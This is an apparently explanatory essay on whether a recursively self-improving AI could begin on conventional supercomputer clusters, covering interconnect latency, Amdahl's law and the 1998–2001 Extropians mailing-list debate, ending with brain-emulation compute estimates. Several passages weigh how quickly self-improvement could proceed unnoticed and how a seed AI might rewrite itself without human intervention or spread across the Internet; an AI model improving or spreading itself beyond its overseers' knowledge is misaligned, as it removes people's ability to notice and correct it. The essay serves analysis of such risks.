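# Could a self-improving AI start on conventional supercomputers, and would it need a different kind of machine?

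## What the question asks, and how a cluster works

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems then do the next round of improving. A conventional supercomputer is a cluster of many separate computers, each with its own processors and memory, that work together by sending messages over a network. The question is whether recursive self-improvement could begin on such a cluster or would need a different kind of computer. Writers on AI disputed this around 2000, and it matters more in practice now that laboratories report AI doing part of their research. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 of AI that "improves bits of the next AI".

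The answer matters for risk mainly because it affects how quickly self-improvement could happen and how much warning others would have. If existing machines are enough, self-improvement could speed up without waiting for new factories. An operator can copy a better program across a cluster in minutes or hours, without anyone outside the building necessarily noticing. New hardware takes longer and is harder to hide, because engineers have to design the chips, factories have to make them, and the operator needs a building and electricity. Governments and rival laboratories can watch most of those steps and have time to respond. Even if existing machines are enough to begin with, progress could still be slow.

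The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Much of the argument around 2000 used a narrower term, seed AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, claimed to have coined the term. His mailing-list message *Re: seed AI* (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Seed AI*, an entry on the community discussion site LessWrong, adds that the program would probably start with minimal intelligence and would rewrite itself without human intervention.

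The narrower term, "seed AI", suggests that the hardware has to run a single program that rewrites its own code. Recursive self-improvement also covers a laboratory where thousands of copies of a model write code and run experiments for the next model, while people still choose the goals. A single tightly connected program may need very different hardware from thousands of loosely connected copies.

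### Three claims

"A self-improving AI could run on a cluster" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

The weakest claim is that the loop can start on existing clusters. This requires only that some AI running on them can improve AI systems in a way that helps with the next improvement. A stronger claim is that the loop can go far on them, with many rounds of useful improvement before the hardware stops it. A third claim is that another architecture would be faster, cheaper or less wasteful for this work.

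These claims can be true or false in almost any combination. If someone showed that a differently built machine would run a self-improving AI ten times faster, that would support the comparative claim. It would be only weak evidence against the claim that the loop can start on a cluster, because the cluster might just take longer or cost more. To show that the loop cannot start, one would need to find a step that clusters cannot do at all, or do so slowly that nobody could afford to run it. A successful start would not show how far the loop would go, since early improvements may be the easy ones. The comparison between machines also has to count the cost of switching, including rewriting software and losing the low prices that existing factories make possible.

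The claims also have different implications for warning. If a self-improvement loop starts on existing clusters but soon stalls there, further progress would still visibly depend on new hardware. If the loop can go far on existing clusters, that warning sign disappears, even if another design would work better.

### The parts of a cluster

A processor follows instructions and does arithmetic, and memory holds the instructions and the numbers. A node is one complete computer in the cluster, with its own processors, memory and a connection to the outside. The interconnect is the network that joins the nodes.

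In 1994, NASA began building the Beowulf cluster, a well-known early design, from ordinary personal computers. *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (Bader, 2026) describes a prototype with 16 nodes, each with a single 66 MHz Intel processor, connected by standard office Ethernet. Bader built a competing design called Roadrunner, so he is not a neutral judge of which mattered more, but the specifications are useful. LosLobos, a cluster Bader developed with IBM, entered the list of the world's fastest computers in the summer of 2000 with 256 two-processor nodes. It could do 375 billion FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.

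El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California commissioned in 2024, has the same basic plan. The laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 11,520 nodes and a peak of about 2.8 billion billion FLOP per second, some seven million times that of LosLobos. Most of its nodes hold four processors that share 512 GiB of memory, and each of these nodes has a peak more than 600 times that of the whole LosLobos cluster. A program that needed an entire cluster in 2000 may therefore run on one node today without using the network.

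The boundary between nodes changes how people write programs. Within a node, processors can usually share memory, so one can read a number that another has written. Nodes have no common memory. A tutorial by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes the usual solution, message passing, in which one node sends data and another carries out a matching receive. The common standard is MPI, the Message Passing Interface, whose first part appeared in 1994. MPI moves the data, but the programmer has to divide the problem, choose which node holds which piece, and work out in advance which nodes will need what data and when.

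That is hard for programs in which any part may need to consult one large body of data at any moment. Bader quotes the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, who admired Beowulf clusters for their price but noted that they performed poorly on applications needing large shared memory. But laboratories built such clusters for other problems, including simulations of galaxies under gravity. Whether a cluster can run a program well therefore depends on how the program is structured.

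### Bandwidth and latency

Two numbers describe a link. Bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and latency is the delay before a message, however small, arrives. To a first approximation the time for a message of m bytes is

t = L + m/B

where L is the latency and B the bandwidth. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, use a fuller version that adds the processor's own time for handling each message, but the simple formula is enough to show why programmers avoid small messages.

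Myrinet, the specialised network in LosLobos, has a bandwidth of 1.28 gigabits per second, or 160 MB/s, and a latency of tens of microseconds, according to Bader. If the latency is 20 microseconds, a program that sends a million eight-byte numbers one at a time, waiting for each to arrive, needs about 20 seconds, nearly all of it delay. Sending the same numbers in one message takes about a twentieth of a second. *Parallel Clusters with MPI*, a set of 2008 lecture notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, recommends working out beforehand what data the other node will need, then sending it all at once.

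The table below compares typical links in a cluster of about 2000 with those of 2026. The network figures for 2000 are based on Bader. For links within a modern node, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 1,800 GB/s for the B200, a recent Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of processor that does most AI computing). That figure combines both directions, so the table shows half of it. The latency within a node and the bandwidth between nodes come from Bonato and colleagues. The latencies between nodes come from *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication* (De Sensi, Pichetti and colleagues, 2024), which measured them on two European supercomputers. A tilde marks a round engineering estimate, accurate only to an order of magnitude.

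| Link | Bandwidth, about 2000 | Latency, about 2000 | Bandwidth, 2026 | Latency, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a chip | ~ a few GB/s | ~ a few nanoseconds | ~ tens of TB/s | ~ tens of nanoseconds |
| Within a node | ~1 GB/s (processor to shared memory) | ~100–200 nanoseconds | 900 GB/s per GPU (GPU to GPU) | a few hundred nanoseconds |
| Between nodes | 12.5 MB/s (Fast Ethernet); 160 MB/s (Myrinet) | ~100 microseconds (Fast Ethernet); tens of microseconds (Myrinet) | 25–200 GB/s per link | 2–6 microseconds |
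| Over the Internet | ~7 KB/s (telephone modem) to a few MB/s (university line) | ~ tens to hundreds of milliseconds | ~10–100 MB/s (ordinary wired connection) | ~ tens to hundreds of milliseconds |

The rows for a node are not exactly comparable, since the older figure is for memory and the newer one is for links between GPUs. Even so, the drop in bandwidth at the edge of a node has not grown drastically. Bandwidth fell by a factor of about 80 with Fast Ethernet and about 6 with Myrinet. It falls by a factor of 9 on the Microsoft cluster that Bonato and colleagues studied, where each B200 has its own 100 GB/s connection to the network. The edge of a node also matters less in that cluster, because the fast GPU links connect all 72 GPUs in a rack of 18 nodes.

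Networks have become much faster, but processors have sped up even more, so a processor now loses more computation while it waits for a message. A LosLobos processor at peak speed could do roughly 15,000 FLOP in a 20-microsecond delay. An El Capitan processor could do about 250 million in 4 microseconds, the delay that Bonato and colleagues give for Alps, a Swiss machine with the same make of network as El Capitan. Messages also have to be larger for the transfer to take as long as the delay, about 3 KB on Myrinet and about 100 KB on Alps, which has links of 25 GB/s. A program that stops for many small messages therefore wastes far more of a modern machine than of an old one.

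The speed of a cluster's interconnect depends partly on what the buyer chooses. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 1996–1997, used ordinary Intel processors but had a custom network that carried 800 MB/s between nodes. The whole machine cost about $46 million. Beowulf's designers chose cheaper parts. According to Bader, their rule of thumb in 1998 was to spend about a quarter of the budget on the network. They left out Myrinet because a card cost about $1,400, when the rest of a node cost $1,600 to $1,800. The proportion has hardly changed since, as Bonato and colleagues put the network at roughly 20% of the cost of training the most advanced models. Designs range continuously from the cheapest cluster to a purpose-built machine, so "a different kind of computer" is a less distinct category than it sounds.

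Spending more does little to reduce the delay caused by distance, though. Light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so a message needs at least 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 km. This limit was the same in 2000, which is why the Internet's latency barely changes across the table while its bandwidth rises.

### Amdahl's law

Some problems divide almost perfectly among many computers. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, spread its work over the Internet to the home computers of more than 1.7 million users, and those computers had no need to exchange results. Other problems contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. Those steps limit how much extra processors can help, and faster links do not help with them.

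Amdahl's law puts a number on the limit. Let s be the share of the work that cannot be divided, measured as a share of the running time on one processor, and let N be the number of processors. The undivided part still takes s. The rest, 1 − s, takes (1 − s)/N if it divides perfectly. The speed-up is therefore

S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 1% and 1,000 processors, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.00099, and the speed-up is about 91. With 10,000 processors, it is about 99. The speed-up can never exceed 100, because the 1% of the work that isn't divided takes the same time however many processors there are. El Capitan has 44,544 processors, and a program using all of them would need an s of about 1 in 44,500 or less to get at least half the ideal speed-up.

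The formula is optimistic in that it ignores communication time. Processors also wait for messages and for one another. Many programs rely on collective operations, in which many processors work together on a step such as summing a value across all of them. The step finishes only when the slowest processor has done its part. Because of these delays, adding processors past some point can make a program slower.

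It is also pessimistic, or at least easy to misread, because it assumes the problem stays the same size. People who get a larger machine usually attempt a larger problem, and the part of the work that can't be divided often grows more slowly than the rest. Lawrence Livermore's tutorial describes a grid simulation that spends 85 seconds on divisible work and 15 seconds on the rest, which caps the speed-up at just under 7. Doubling the grid in both dimensions and halving the time step increases the divisible work to 680 seconds but leaves the rest at 15, so the cap rises to about 46 with the same program on the same machine.

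The problem alone doesn't determine s, either. *Parallel Algorithm Design & Performance Analysis*, a set of 2009 lecture notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, points out that shrinking the sequential part may take new algorithms in one place and better hardware in another. The Livermore tutorial gives the example of the Fibonacci series, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Computed that way, the first 10,000 members have to come one after another, so a cluster doesn't help. But Binet's formula gives any member directly from its position in the series, so 10,000 processors could each compute one at the same time. Similarly, the first version of a self-improving AI might run badly on a cluster, but finding a version that divides better is the sort of improvement it would be built to make.

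## 1998–2001: the dispute over starting on a Beowulf cluster

Much of the argument about what machine a seed AI would need took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to carry humans far beyond their biological limits. Nobody on the list had a working seed AI, so members argued from what they knew about computers and from guesses about what a mind would need.

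Davis (1999), in *Is an SI possible with todays hardware?* ("SI" meant superintelligence), asked whether anyone could build a self-enhancing AI from the hardware of the day. He set aside software, money, electricity and cooling, and asked whether enough processors and memory would fit into a space small enough that messages between them wouldn't slow the whole system down. His example was a disc, half hardware and half coolant channels, from a hundred metres to several kilometres across.

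Yudkowsky replied the same day that he thought a single supercomputer could run a seed AI in 2020 at the earliest, and a Beowulf cluster could run one in 2010. He thought a "super-Beowulf", meaning software that made a large part of the Internet behave as one parallel computer, could run a seed AI immediately if somebody had the program. He gave no calculations for these estimates. For the Internet version, he said the early AI would have to write distributed software better than people can, which he found fairly plausible because people have no intuitions for that kind of programming.

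Two disagreements grew out of exchanges like this one. Eugene Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address, thought clusters were the wrong sort of machine for a mind. James Rogers had no objection to clusters but thought the Internet was useless for AI.

### Leitl's two bottlenecks

Leitl (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, named two obstacles to AI: getting hardware with enough speed and memory, and finding a way to program it to act intelligently. He thought researchers had to solve both problems together, because physics limits how a machine can move data, and a program that needs to move its data some other way will run badly on it. If that is right, a faster computer with the same layout might not help much.

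Leitl proposed two stages. In the first, researchers would use whatever hardware they had to search for a general way of making digital systems behave intelligently, taking hints from neuroscience and from artificial life, the simulation of evolving organisms. In the second, the systems they found would improve themselves, looking for the best combination of hardware and software. He expected the systems to do this on their own, and he wanted people to approach this stage "very, very carefully".

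So his scheme also starts on existing computers, but it begins as a search that people run. Recursive self-improvement comes later, and by then the machine is changing along with the program.

The search had to be large because Leitl didn't believe people could write an intelligent program by hand. Human-coded AI "will never become relevant", he wrote in September 1999, naming Yudkowsky as someone who thought otherwise. Evolution had produced minds without anyone understanding how they worked, and he thought a computer could do the same. He proposed evolving a network of simple units, with sensors feeding one end and the other end driving muscles or motors. A genome would set how many kinds of unit there were, how they connected, and how the connections changed with use. The genome would also include the rules for mutating it, so that those rules could evolve to produce useful mutations more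 often.

A search like this uses a lot of computing because each candidate has to run before it can be scored. Leitl later wrote that the first use for many large machines would be to find out how to use them. Brute force could replace human ingenuity, which he considered scarce and not becoming less so. He also thought a machine's memory and speed had to pass some threshold, though he gave no figure for it. In October 2000 he wrote that below this threshold, even provably optimal software would not get beyond human level.

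### Cellular automata on a lattice of signal processors

Leitl wanted to build his networks as cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a little data. At every step, each cell updates its value based on its current value and those of its neighbours. He saw a resemblance to the brain, where most connections are short and only a few are long. He also liked that the design could move from one technology to another. Researchers could begin with software on existing chips, then make a silicon wafer holding almost a billion cells, and eventually build the cells from molecules.

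For the near term, Leitl favoured digital signal processors (DSPs), cheap chips for handling data such as sound and radio signals. In *COMP: AI substrate* (Leitl, 1999), he designed a machine around the SHARC, a DSP made by Analog Devices. Each SHARC had half a megabyte of on-chip memory and six links for connecting directly to other SHARCs, the number a chip needs in a cubic lattice. About 4,000 of them would fit into a twentieth of a cubic metre and have a peak of 2.5 trillion FLOP per second, nearly seven times that of LosLobos, the 512-processor cluster of 2000. He put the price of the raw chips alone at around $50,000.

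The arithmetic is correct, but the machine would have had 2 GB of memory in total, which is not much for an AI that Leitl himself thought would need "huge gobs of state".

The SHARC's attraction was its fast access to memory. In 1998 Leitl had noted that the AMD K6-2, an ordinary PC processor, had a peak of 1.3 billion FLOP per second but could move only 0.8 GB/s to and from memory, or about 0.6 bytes per FLOP. The SHARC's figures were 0.6 billion FLOP per second and 1.6 GB/s, or about 2.7 bytes per FLOP. A cellular automaton does little arithmetic on each cell but has to fetch every cell at every update, so it would leave much more of the K6-2's arithmetic capacity unused than the SHARC's.

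Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, had gone further and commissioned special hardware. His CAM-Brain Machine (CAM stands for cellular automaton machine) evolved artificial neural circuits inside a cellular automaton, intended to control a small robot. Billy Brown, another member of the list, described it in February 1999. It used 72 FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. The machine simulated 1,152 simplified neurons at a time, and by switching rapidly between groups it could simulate about 37 million at roughly the speed of human neurons. Brown wanted to connect many such modules and estimated that each would need 400 MB/s to communicate with its neighbours, two and a half times what a Myrinet link could carry.

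Leitl admired de Garis's approach but called the hardware puny. He would have bought a rack of SHARC processors, which he thought would take less development work, do more, and still be useful for something else if the theory failed. De Garis's project ended around 2001 without a working robot brain, and the AI systems that later became dominant did not descend from it. This outcome is weak evidence about hardware, since evolved circuits could have failed on any machine. But it illustrates the risk Leitl pointed to, that a special machine ties its owner to one theory of intelligence. His own lattice carried some of that risk, because half a megabyte per processor suits cellular automata much better than most other programs.

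### What the links had to carry

Leitl's October 2000 message gives enough figures to test his preference for DSPs over a Beowulf cluster. He imagined 1,000 chips, each with about a megabyte of memory holding a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 one-byte cells, for a billion cells in all. He guessed the machine would update every cell about 100 times a second, depending on the speed of the links.

Only cells on the surface of a cube have neighbours in another chip, so each chip has to send only those cells' values. With six faces of 10,000 cells each, that is about 60,000 bytes per update, or 6% of the chip's contents. At 100 updates a second, each chip sends 6 MB/s, about half of Fast Ethernet's 12.5 MB/s, so the cheapest cluster network would have been enough for Leitl's own example. Myrinet carried 160 MB/s, and the six links on a SHARC carried 600 MB/s together.

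Cellular automata are unusually easy to run on clusters. If each PC holds a cube n cells wide, the share of cells it has to send to other nodes is 6n²/n³, or 6/n, so the share falls as the cubes get bigger. A PC holding a cube 500 cells wide would send only 1.2% of its cells per update. Adding nodes to simulate a larger grid doesn't increase the amount each node has to send, because each still has only six neighbours. Leitl knew this and counted it as a reason to choose cellular automata.

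His case for better links depends on wanting more speed. He put the brain's basic time step at about a millisecond. If one update stands for one millisecond of brain activity, 100 updates a second is ten times slower than the brain. Running faster on the same chips means putting fewer cells on each chip. Smaller cubes of cells have more surface relative to their volume, and each chip has less time to send the surface data.

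The table shows this calculation. It assumes that each processor does 600 million FLOP per second, the SHARC's peak, and needs six FLOP to update each cell, as Leitl's figures imply. It also assumes that a node sends its six messages one after another, with a delay of 100 microseconds each on Fast Ethernet and 20 on Myrinet. Where a value is above 100%, the network cannot keep up.

| Updates per second | Cells per processor | Data sent per update | Share of each update spent on messages, Fast Ethernet | The same, Myrinet |
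|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 60 KB | 54% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 13 KB | 160% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.8 KB | 820% | 140% |

Fast Ethernet is too slow to run a brain-like automaton at the speed of a brain. Myrinet can do that, but not at ten times the speed, because the delays alone would last longer than an update. A programmer could improve these figures somewhat by sending messages simultaneously or by computing while they travel. So Leitl had a reasonable case against the cheapest Beowulf clusters, but much of it doesn't apply to clusters with a better network. The case for a lattice of DSPs is strongest when the goal is to run the automaton much faster than a brain.

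### "Prototypes is all they're good for"

By September 2001 Leitl's tone was harsher. He wrote that current hardware was far too slow for anyone to implement AI on it. He still recommended Beowulf clusters in the same message as the best value for money, perhaps for another decade. He thought clusters worked well up to several thousand nodes. Beyond that, he expected floor space, electricity, cooling and breakdowns to make them poor value. He also expected AI to divide easily among many processors but to run short of memory bandwidth, so he preferred many cheap nodes with a good network to a few machines in which several processors shared one memory.

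He also objected to the basic design of computers, in which a processor fetches numbers from a passive memory and works through them in sequence. With a million nodes, he wrote, one would want to drop both the operating system and the division between processor and memory. He thought clusters were great for prototypes, but "prototypes is all they're good for". He didn't expect the computer industry to fix the design unprompted, and had remarked in May 2001 that the average software developer already found computers plenty fast.

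Showing that a machine is too slow for AI requires an estimate of how much computing AI needs. Leitl reasoned from the brain, which he described as extremely busy and, judging by past estimates, probably about as efficient as such a system could be. A program that closely copied the brain's workings would therefore need a lot of computing. A program that reached the same abilities another way might need much less, and Leitl could not rule that out. He also had no evolved system of notable intelligence to measure.

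Those who thought the hardware was sufficient had no better support for their view. In August 2001 Charles Hixson, another member of the list, recalled a projection that a seed AI would need at least 32 processors running at 2 GHz. He calculated that about $10,000 would buy twice that by the end of the year. Leitl asked why it shouldn't be 42 processors, or 420.

Leitl's argument mostly supports the claim that another kind of machine would be better for AI, and gives less support to the claim that nobody could start on a cluster. His own plan began with an evolutionary search, in which thousands of candidates can run separately and return only a score. A cluster suits that work well, as long as each candidate fits on one node or a few. If intelligence appears only in larger candidates, the network matters again. This was part of what he meant by a threshold, but he couldn't say where it lay.

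### Yudkowsky's plan and the Flare language

Yudkowsky put most of his effort into software. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out a series of projects leading to a seed AI, which he wanted by 2010 and preferably by 2005. The plan included a new programming model, a language called Flare. A Flare program, its data and its state while running would all be in XML, a text format that uses labels to mark what each piece of information is. Anyone could add more labels, so a programmer or an AI could attach a note about what a piece of code was for, and other programs could read it.

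Flare was meant to make programs easier for an AI to understand. Yudkowsky thought people were bad at programming because they have no sense for code comparable to their sense of sight. He wanted to give the AI such a sense so that it could first help with ordinary software and later work on itself. An important step was a "self-optimizing compiler", an AI that could translate any program into Flare and from there into fast machine code for whatever processor was available. Since the AI was also a program, it could then rewrite itself in the same way. He thought seed AI required this compiler and the compiler required Flare, although early work could begin in Python, an existing language.

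He acknowledged that Flare did not exist and apologised for describing software that nobody had written. He had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design. He thought a version with parallel features would probably run ten times slower than the ordinary version on one processor. On a hundred processors, he hoped, a program might run at least ten times faster. If he meant faster than the parallel version on one processor, a tenfold gain would only match the speed of the ordinary version on one processor.

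Yudkowsky expected the AI to do better. He thought chip makers kept building large, complicated processors because nobody knew how to program a thousand small ones. Once an AI could rewrite existing programs to run on chips with many small processors, companies like Intel could sell those chips, and supercomputers might have a billion processors. Leitl wanted similar hardware but thought the machine and the program had to develop together, while Yudkowsky thought the software would come first and make the new machines worth building. He left the new machines out of the critical path because new hardware takes years to arrive.

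The plan was to run the final program on machines that already existed or would soon be on the market. Yudkowsky noted that supercomputers increasingly consisted of thousands of ordinary Pentium processors wired together. If a seed AI showed flashes of real creativity but was running out of hardware, he saw three possibilities. The computers in the institute's basement might be enough. If they weren't, the project might spend a couple of million dollars to rent a big enough supercomputer for a few days. If no such machine existed, the researchers would keep working and try again when someone built a better one.

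An earlier version of the plan spread the final program over the Internet. Yudkowsky dropped that idea because he feared it would attract regulation or public protest, not because of slow links. According to a later note at the top of the document, much of it is obsolete. After the Singularity Institute, his research organisation, was founded in July 2000, he thought a small private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources.

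The three cases show that the plan depended little on a particular answer about hardware, and that Yudkowsky had no estimate firm enough to choose between them. He had conceded in a 1998 message, *Human AI to superhuman*, that an AI might optimise itself and still get stuck below human level for lack of raw computing power.

### The exchange of May 2001

On 25 May 2001 Yudkowsky claimed that the Internet already had enough computing power for an AI to surpass humans. He wrote that a seed AI created that year would either advance very quickly or have no significant effect on society.

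Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, was baffled that so many knowledgeable people accepted the claim. The computers on the Internet have a large combined speed, but most programs can't use it because the links between them are slow and have long delays. He thought this made them unsuitable for every plausible AI design, and that most problems would take longer spread over the Internet than on one machine. But he considered a "basement AI" that gained speed as its owner added local machines perfectly feasible.

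Yudkowsky replied that Rogers had forgotten what a seed AI was. If a human can write distributed code at all, then "a reasonably mature seed AI that started out on a tight Beowulf network" should adapt easily to the Internet, and just as easily to FPGAs or nanocomputers. He argued that a task can look impossible only because the mind considering it has no talent for it. For example, creatures that had evolved to write code might think it impossible to make sense of trillions of incoming photons, which people do whenever they open their eyes.

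He agreed that he wouldn't want to develop an AI on the Internet to begin with. Yudkowsky took starting on a cluster for granted, and Rogers thought it was the realistic option. Nobody in the exchange challenged it, so neither man argued for it in any detail.

Yudkowsky's reply concerns a "mature" AI, one that can already program better than people. Such an AI might well adapt to a new machine. But the first version of a seed AI is by definition limited, and it has to run on hardware that suits the program human programmers wrote. The reply therefore bears on how far an AI could spread after a successful start, but it doesn't show that an early AI could reach maturity on a Beowulf cluster.

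### When more computers make a program slower

Rogers thought this missed the point, because an AI might be able to move to the Internet and still be worse off there. He wrote that distributed systems "eventually peak and then start to decrease in performance" as nodes are added, and that the peak comes earlier with slow networks and complex problems. He thought a clever seed AI would work this out and stay where it was.

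A small model shows what this depends on. It is only an illustration, and nobody on the list used it. Suppose one computer would take T₁ seconds to do a job, and N computers can divide the work perfectly but also have to communicate. If every computer has to report in turn to a single coordinator, communication time grows in proportion to N:

T(N) = T₁/N + cN

Here c is the time for one report. Adding computers shrinks the first term and increases the second. To find the fastest N, set the derivative to zero, so that −T₁/N² + c = 0. This gives

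N = √(T₁/c)

With T₁ = 10,000 seconds and c = 0.01 seconds, the job runs fastest on 1,000 computers, where it takes 20 seconds, half of it communication. On a million computers it takes 10,000 seconds, as long as on one. Rogers described this behaviour.

Now suppose the computers combine their results in a tree. They first add up their results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Doubling the number of computers adds only one more round, so communication time grows with the logarithm of N:

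T(N) = T₁/N + c·ln N

Setting the derivative to zero gives −T₁/N² + c/N = 0, so

N = T₁/c

With the same numbers, the job runs fastest on a million computers, taking about 0.15 seconds. Performance still peaks, as Rogers said, but at a thousand times as many computers. In a cellular automaton, where each node exchanges data only with its neighbours, communication time need not grow with N. A simple model of that case has no peak, and adding nodes brings smaller and smaller gains.

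Rogers was right that on a slower network, performance peaks with fewer machines. If c rises a hundredfold to one second, the best number of machines falls from 1,000 to 100 with a coordinator, and from a million to 10,000 with a tree. But the communication pattern makes a bigger difference. Whether an AI would peak "very early indeed" on the Internet, as he claimed, depends on which pattern it uses, and no one could check this because no such AI existed.

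Breakdowns and uneven workloads would strengthen Rogers's case, but the model leaves them out. Like Amdahl's law, it assumes the job stays the same size, which favors his case.

### Large slow thoughts

Yudkowsky accepted that the Internet was slow but replied that an AI could change how it thought, by splitting off many independent packages of work and collecting the results a second, a minute or an hour later. The AI's largest fast thought would be no bigger than before, but it could have "large but very slow thoughts", or a huge number of small fast ones.

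He used a measure called S, which he thought came from the researcher Anders Sandberg. S is the time a message takes to get from one part of a system to any other, divided by the time one part needs for a single step. He wrote that S is about 1 in the brain and would be in the millions or more on the Internet. He thought a mathematical proof that S was high gave no indication of how much this would hold back an AI.

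Yudkowsky didn't apply the measure to a Beowulf cluster. A 1 GHz processor takes 20,000 steps during Myrinet's delay of roughly 20 microseconds, so S would be about 20,000. That is thousands of times better than the Internet but still very far from 1. If some thoughts need an S close to 1 at the speed of the processor, they have to fit inside one node, and a tightly connected Beowulf would help little with them.

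The result changes if the program simulates neurons in real time. Each step then lasts a millisecond, the timescale on which neurons operate, so a network delay of 20 microseconds is only a fiftieth of a step. People who took the brain as their model could therefore find the network of a 2001 cluster adequate, while people who wanted to use the full speed of its processors could find it hopelessly slow.

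Rogers replied that many algorithms cannot be rearranged to run on a loose collection of computers. He said a designer could have any two of scalability, integrity (roughly, keeping data correct and consistent) and stability, but not all three. He assumed that an AI would need integrity and stability, so it would have to give up scalability. A task that took a basement cluster a day might take years over the Internet. He referred to supporting theorems without naming them, and the figure of years was a guess. He also thought the matter was easy to settle by calculating how much work a given algorithm could do on given hardware, but that calculation requires having the algorithm.

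Yudkowsky objected that a real AI would be a system of many components, not one algorithm. If a component ran badly on the Internet, the AI could write another that did the same job with a different algorithm. This would be harder for some kinds of thought. If many operations work on a large body of data and nobody can predict which will need information from which others, there is no good way to divide the work between machines. Those parts of the AI would stay in one place, and the rest could run across the Internet.

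This is a large concession to Rogers, who answered that a system of algorithms is itself an algorithm. He expected the core of an AI to be compact, perhaps under 50,000 lines of code, and to depend on closely linked data. He thought programs that could run on other machines would be too separate from that core to affect it much. Amdahl's law would then limit the speed of the whole system, however many computers ran those programs. Copying the data to other machines would not easily solve the problem, because the copies would have to stay consistent as the AI changed them.

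Rogers and Yudkowsky were both describing programs that nobody had written, and they disagreed mainly about how much of a mind's work is closely linked. Rogers assumed that nearly all the important work was, while Yudkowsky assumed that an intelligent enough programmer could separate a useful part of it.

### A divided workload

Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AI system called Webmind, and his early thinking was closer to Leitl's. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript he wrote with Ted Goertzel, describes his first idea, which was that Webmind would need special equipment, possibly a biological computer that grew its own memory. He concluded that this was a couple of decades away and turned to existing parallel supercomputers, though these were rare and hard to get time on.

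In the May 2001 exchange, Goertzel divided the AI's work according to the hardware and network connection each task needed. He said that real-time conversation, perception, action and some logical reasoning in which each step depends on the last needed a supercomputer or a powerful cluster. Computers with a constant fast connection could evolve new procedures for the AI, using a central server to test each one. Even computers on dial-up connections could analyse old records to find better settings for the system. His team had designed a framework for this called Webworld but had built only a crude prototype.

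Goertzel's division fits neither extreme position well. A central machine does the tightly linked work, and a large outer group searches for improvements to it. The outer group can affect the core a great deal, because a better procedure improves the core even if it was found slowly. Rogers overlooked this in arguing that loosely connected work would have almost no effect on the core. Still, Goertzel had not shown that such a search would find improvements important enough to keep the process going.

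Leitl (2001), in *AIs on the Internut*, briefly joined the dispute and sided with Rogers, at least for the time being. He argued that the Internet's links were slow and that it branched from a central backbone like a tree, while a mind would do better with a mesh of local connections and a few long ones. He thought the situation might change in several decades with optical networks and reconfigurable chips. The previous October he had called the Internet as a whole "certainly adequate" for a dangerous AI, so either his view had changed or he had earlier considered only the number of processors and not the links between them.

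Hal Finney, another participant, thought the only correct statement was that nobody knew. He agreed with Rogers that few problems suited the Internet, and with Yudkowsky that nobody could rule out a design for a mind that did. Finney also noted that the AI might never get started if it needed the Internet's computing power to become superhuman but had to be superhuman before it could redesign itself to use that power. He credited Yudkowsky with one way out, an AI that was brilliant at software design and poor at everything else.

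The same circular problem could arise on a Beowulf cluster. If the first program people write runs too badly there to become a good programmer, it will never produce the version that runs well. Finney's solution also applies, and it requires less of the AI here. People already programmed clusters, so an AI would need only ordinary professional skill to take over, and people could help it until then.

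Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might get caught in such a circle on the Internet, and that everyone would then have to wait until somebody could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. With steady progress, he wrote, an AI able to take off using the whole Internet would come only a month or two before one able to do so on the fastest supercomputer. A month or two after that, its developers' own machine would be enough. He offered no evidence for these intervals, which depend on how much computing a mind needs and how quickly better software reduces that amount. In 2001 nobody on the list could reliably estimate either.

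## 2008–2025: estimating the machine from the brain

Leitl had already used the brain, the only working example of a mind, as a loose guide to how much computing an AI would need. Over the next two decades, several researchers made more careful estimates, which range from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, a factor of a trillion. The estimates differ mainly because a faithful copy of a brain needs far more computing than a program that does the same work. Most of them also counted only arithmetic, which is the easiest part of the machine to buy.

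### Copying a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a plan for making a faithful copy of a brain. Researchers would slice and scan the brain, map its connections and run the map as a program. They would need to understand how each small part responds to the parts around it, but not how the brain produces thought. The plan came out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, in which Leitl took part.

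The amount of computing needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom used a scale of eleven levels, running from large functional modules down to quantum effects. In an informal poll, most participants put the necessary detail between levels 4 and 6. Level 4 treats each neuron as a single unit that sends out a pulse, or spike, when its inputs are strong enough. The spikes travel through connections, called synapses, whose strength can change. Level 5 divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks the voltages and currents in each. Level 6 adds chemical concentrations.

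The arithmetic requirement is the number of parts multiplied by the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second. Level 5 has 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates per second, so it needs 10²² FLOP per second. Level 6 has a thousand times as many quantities to track and needs 10²⁵. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom give 10¹⁸, but their inputs (10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second) multiply to 10¹⁹.

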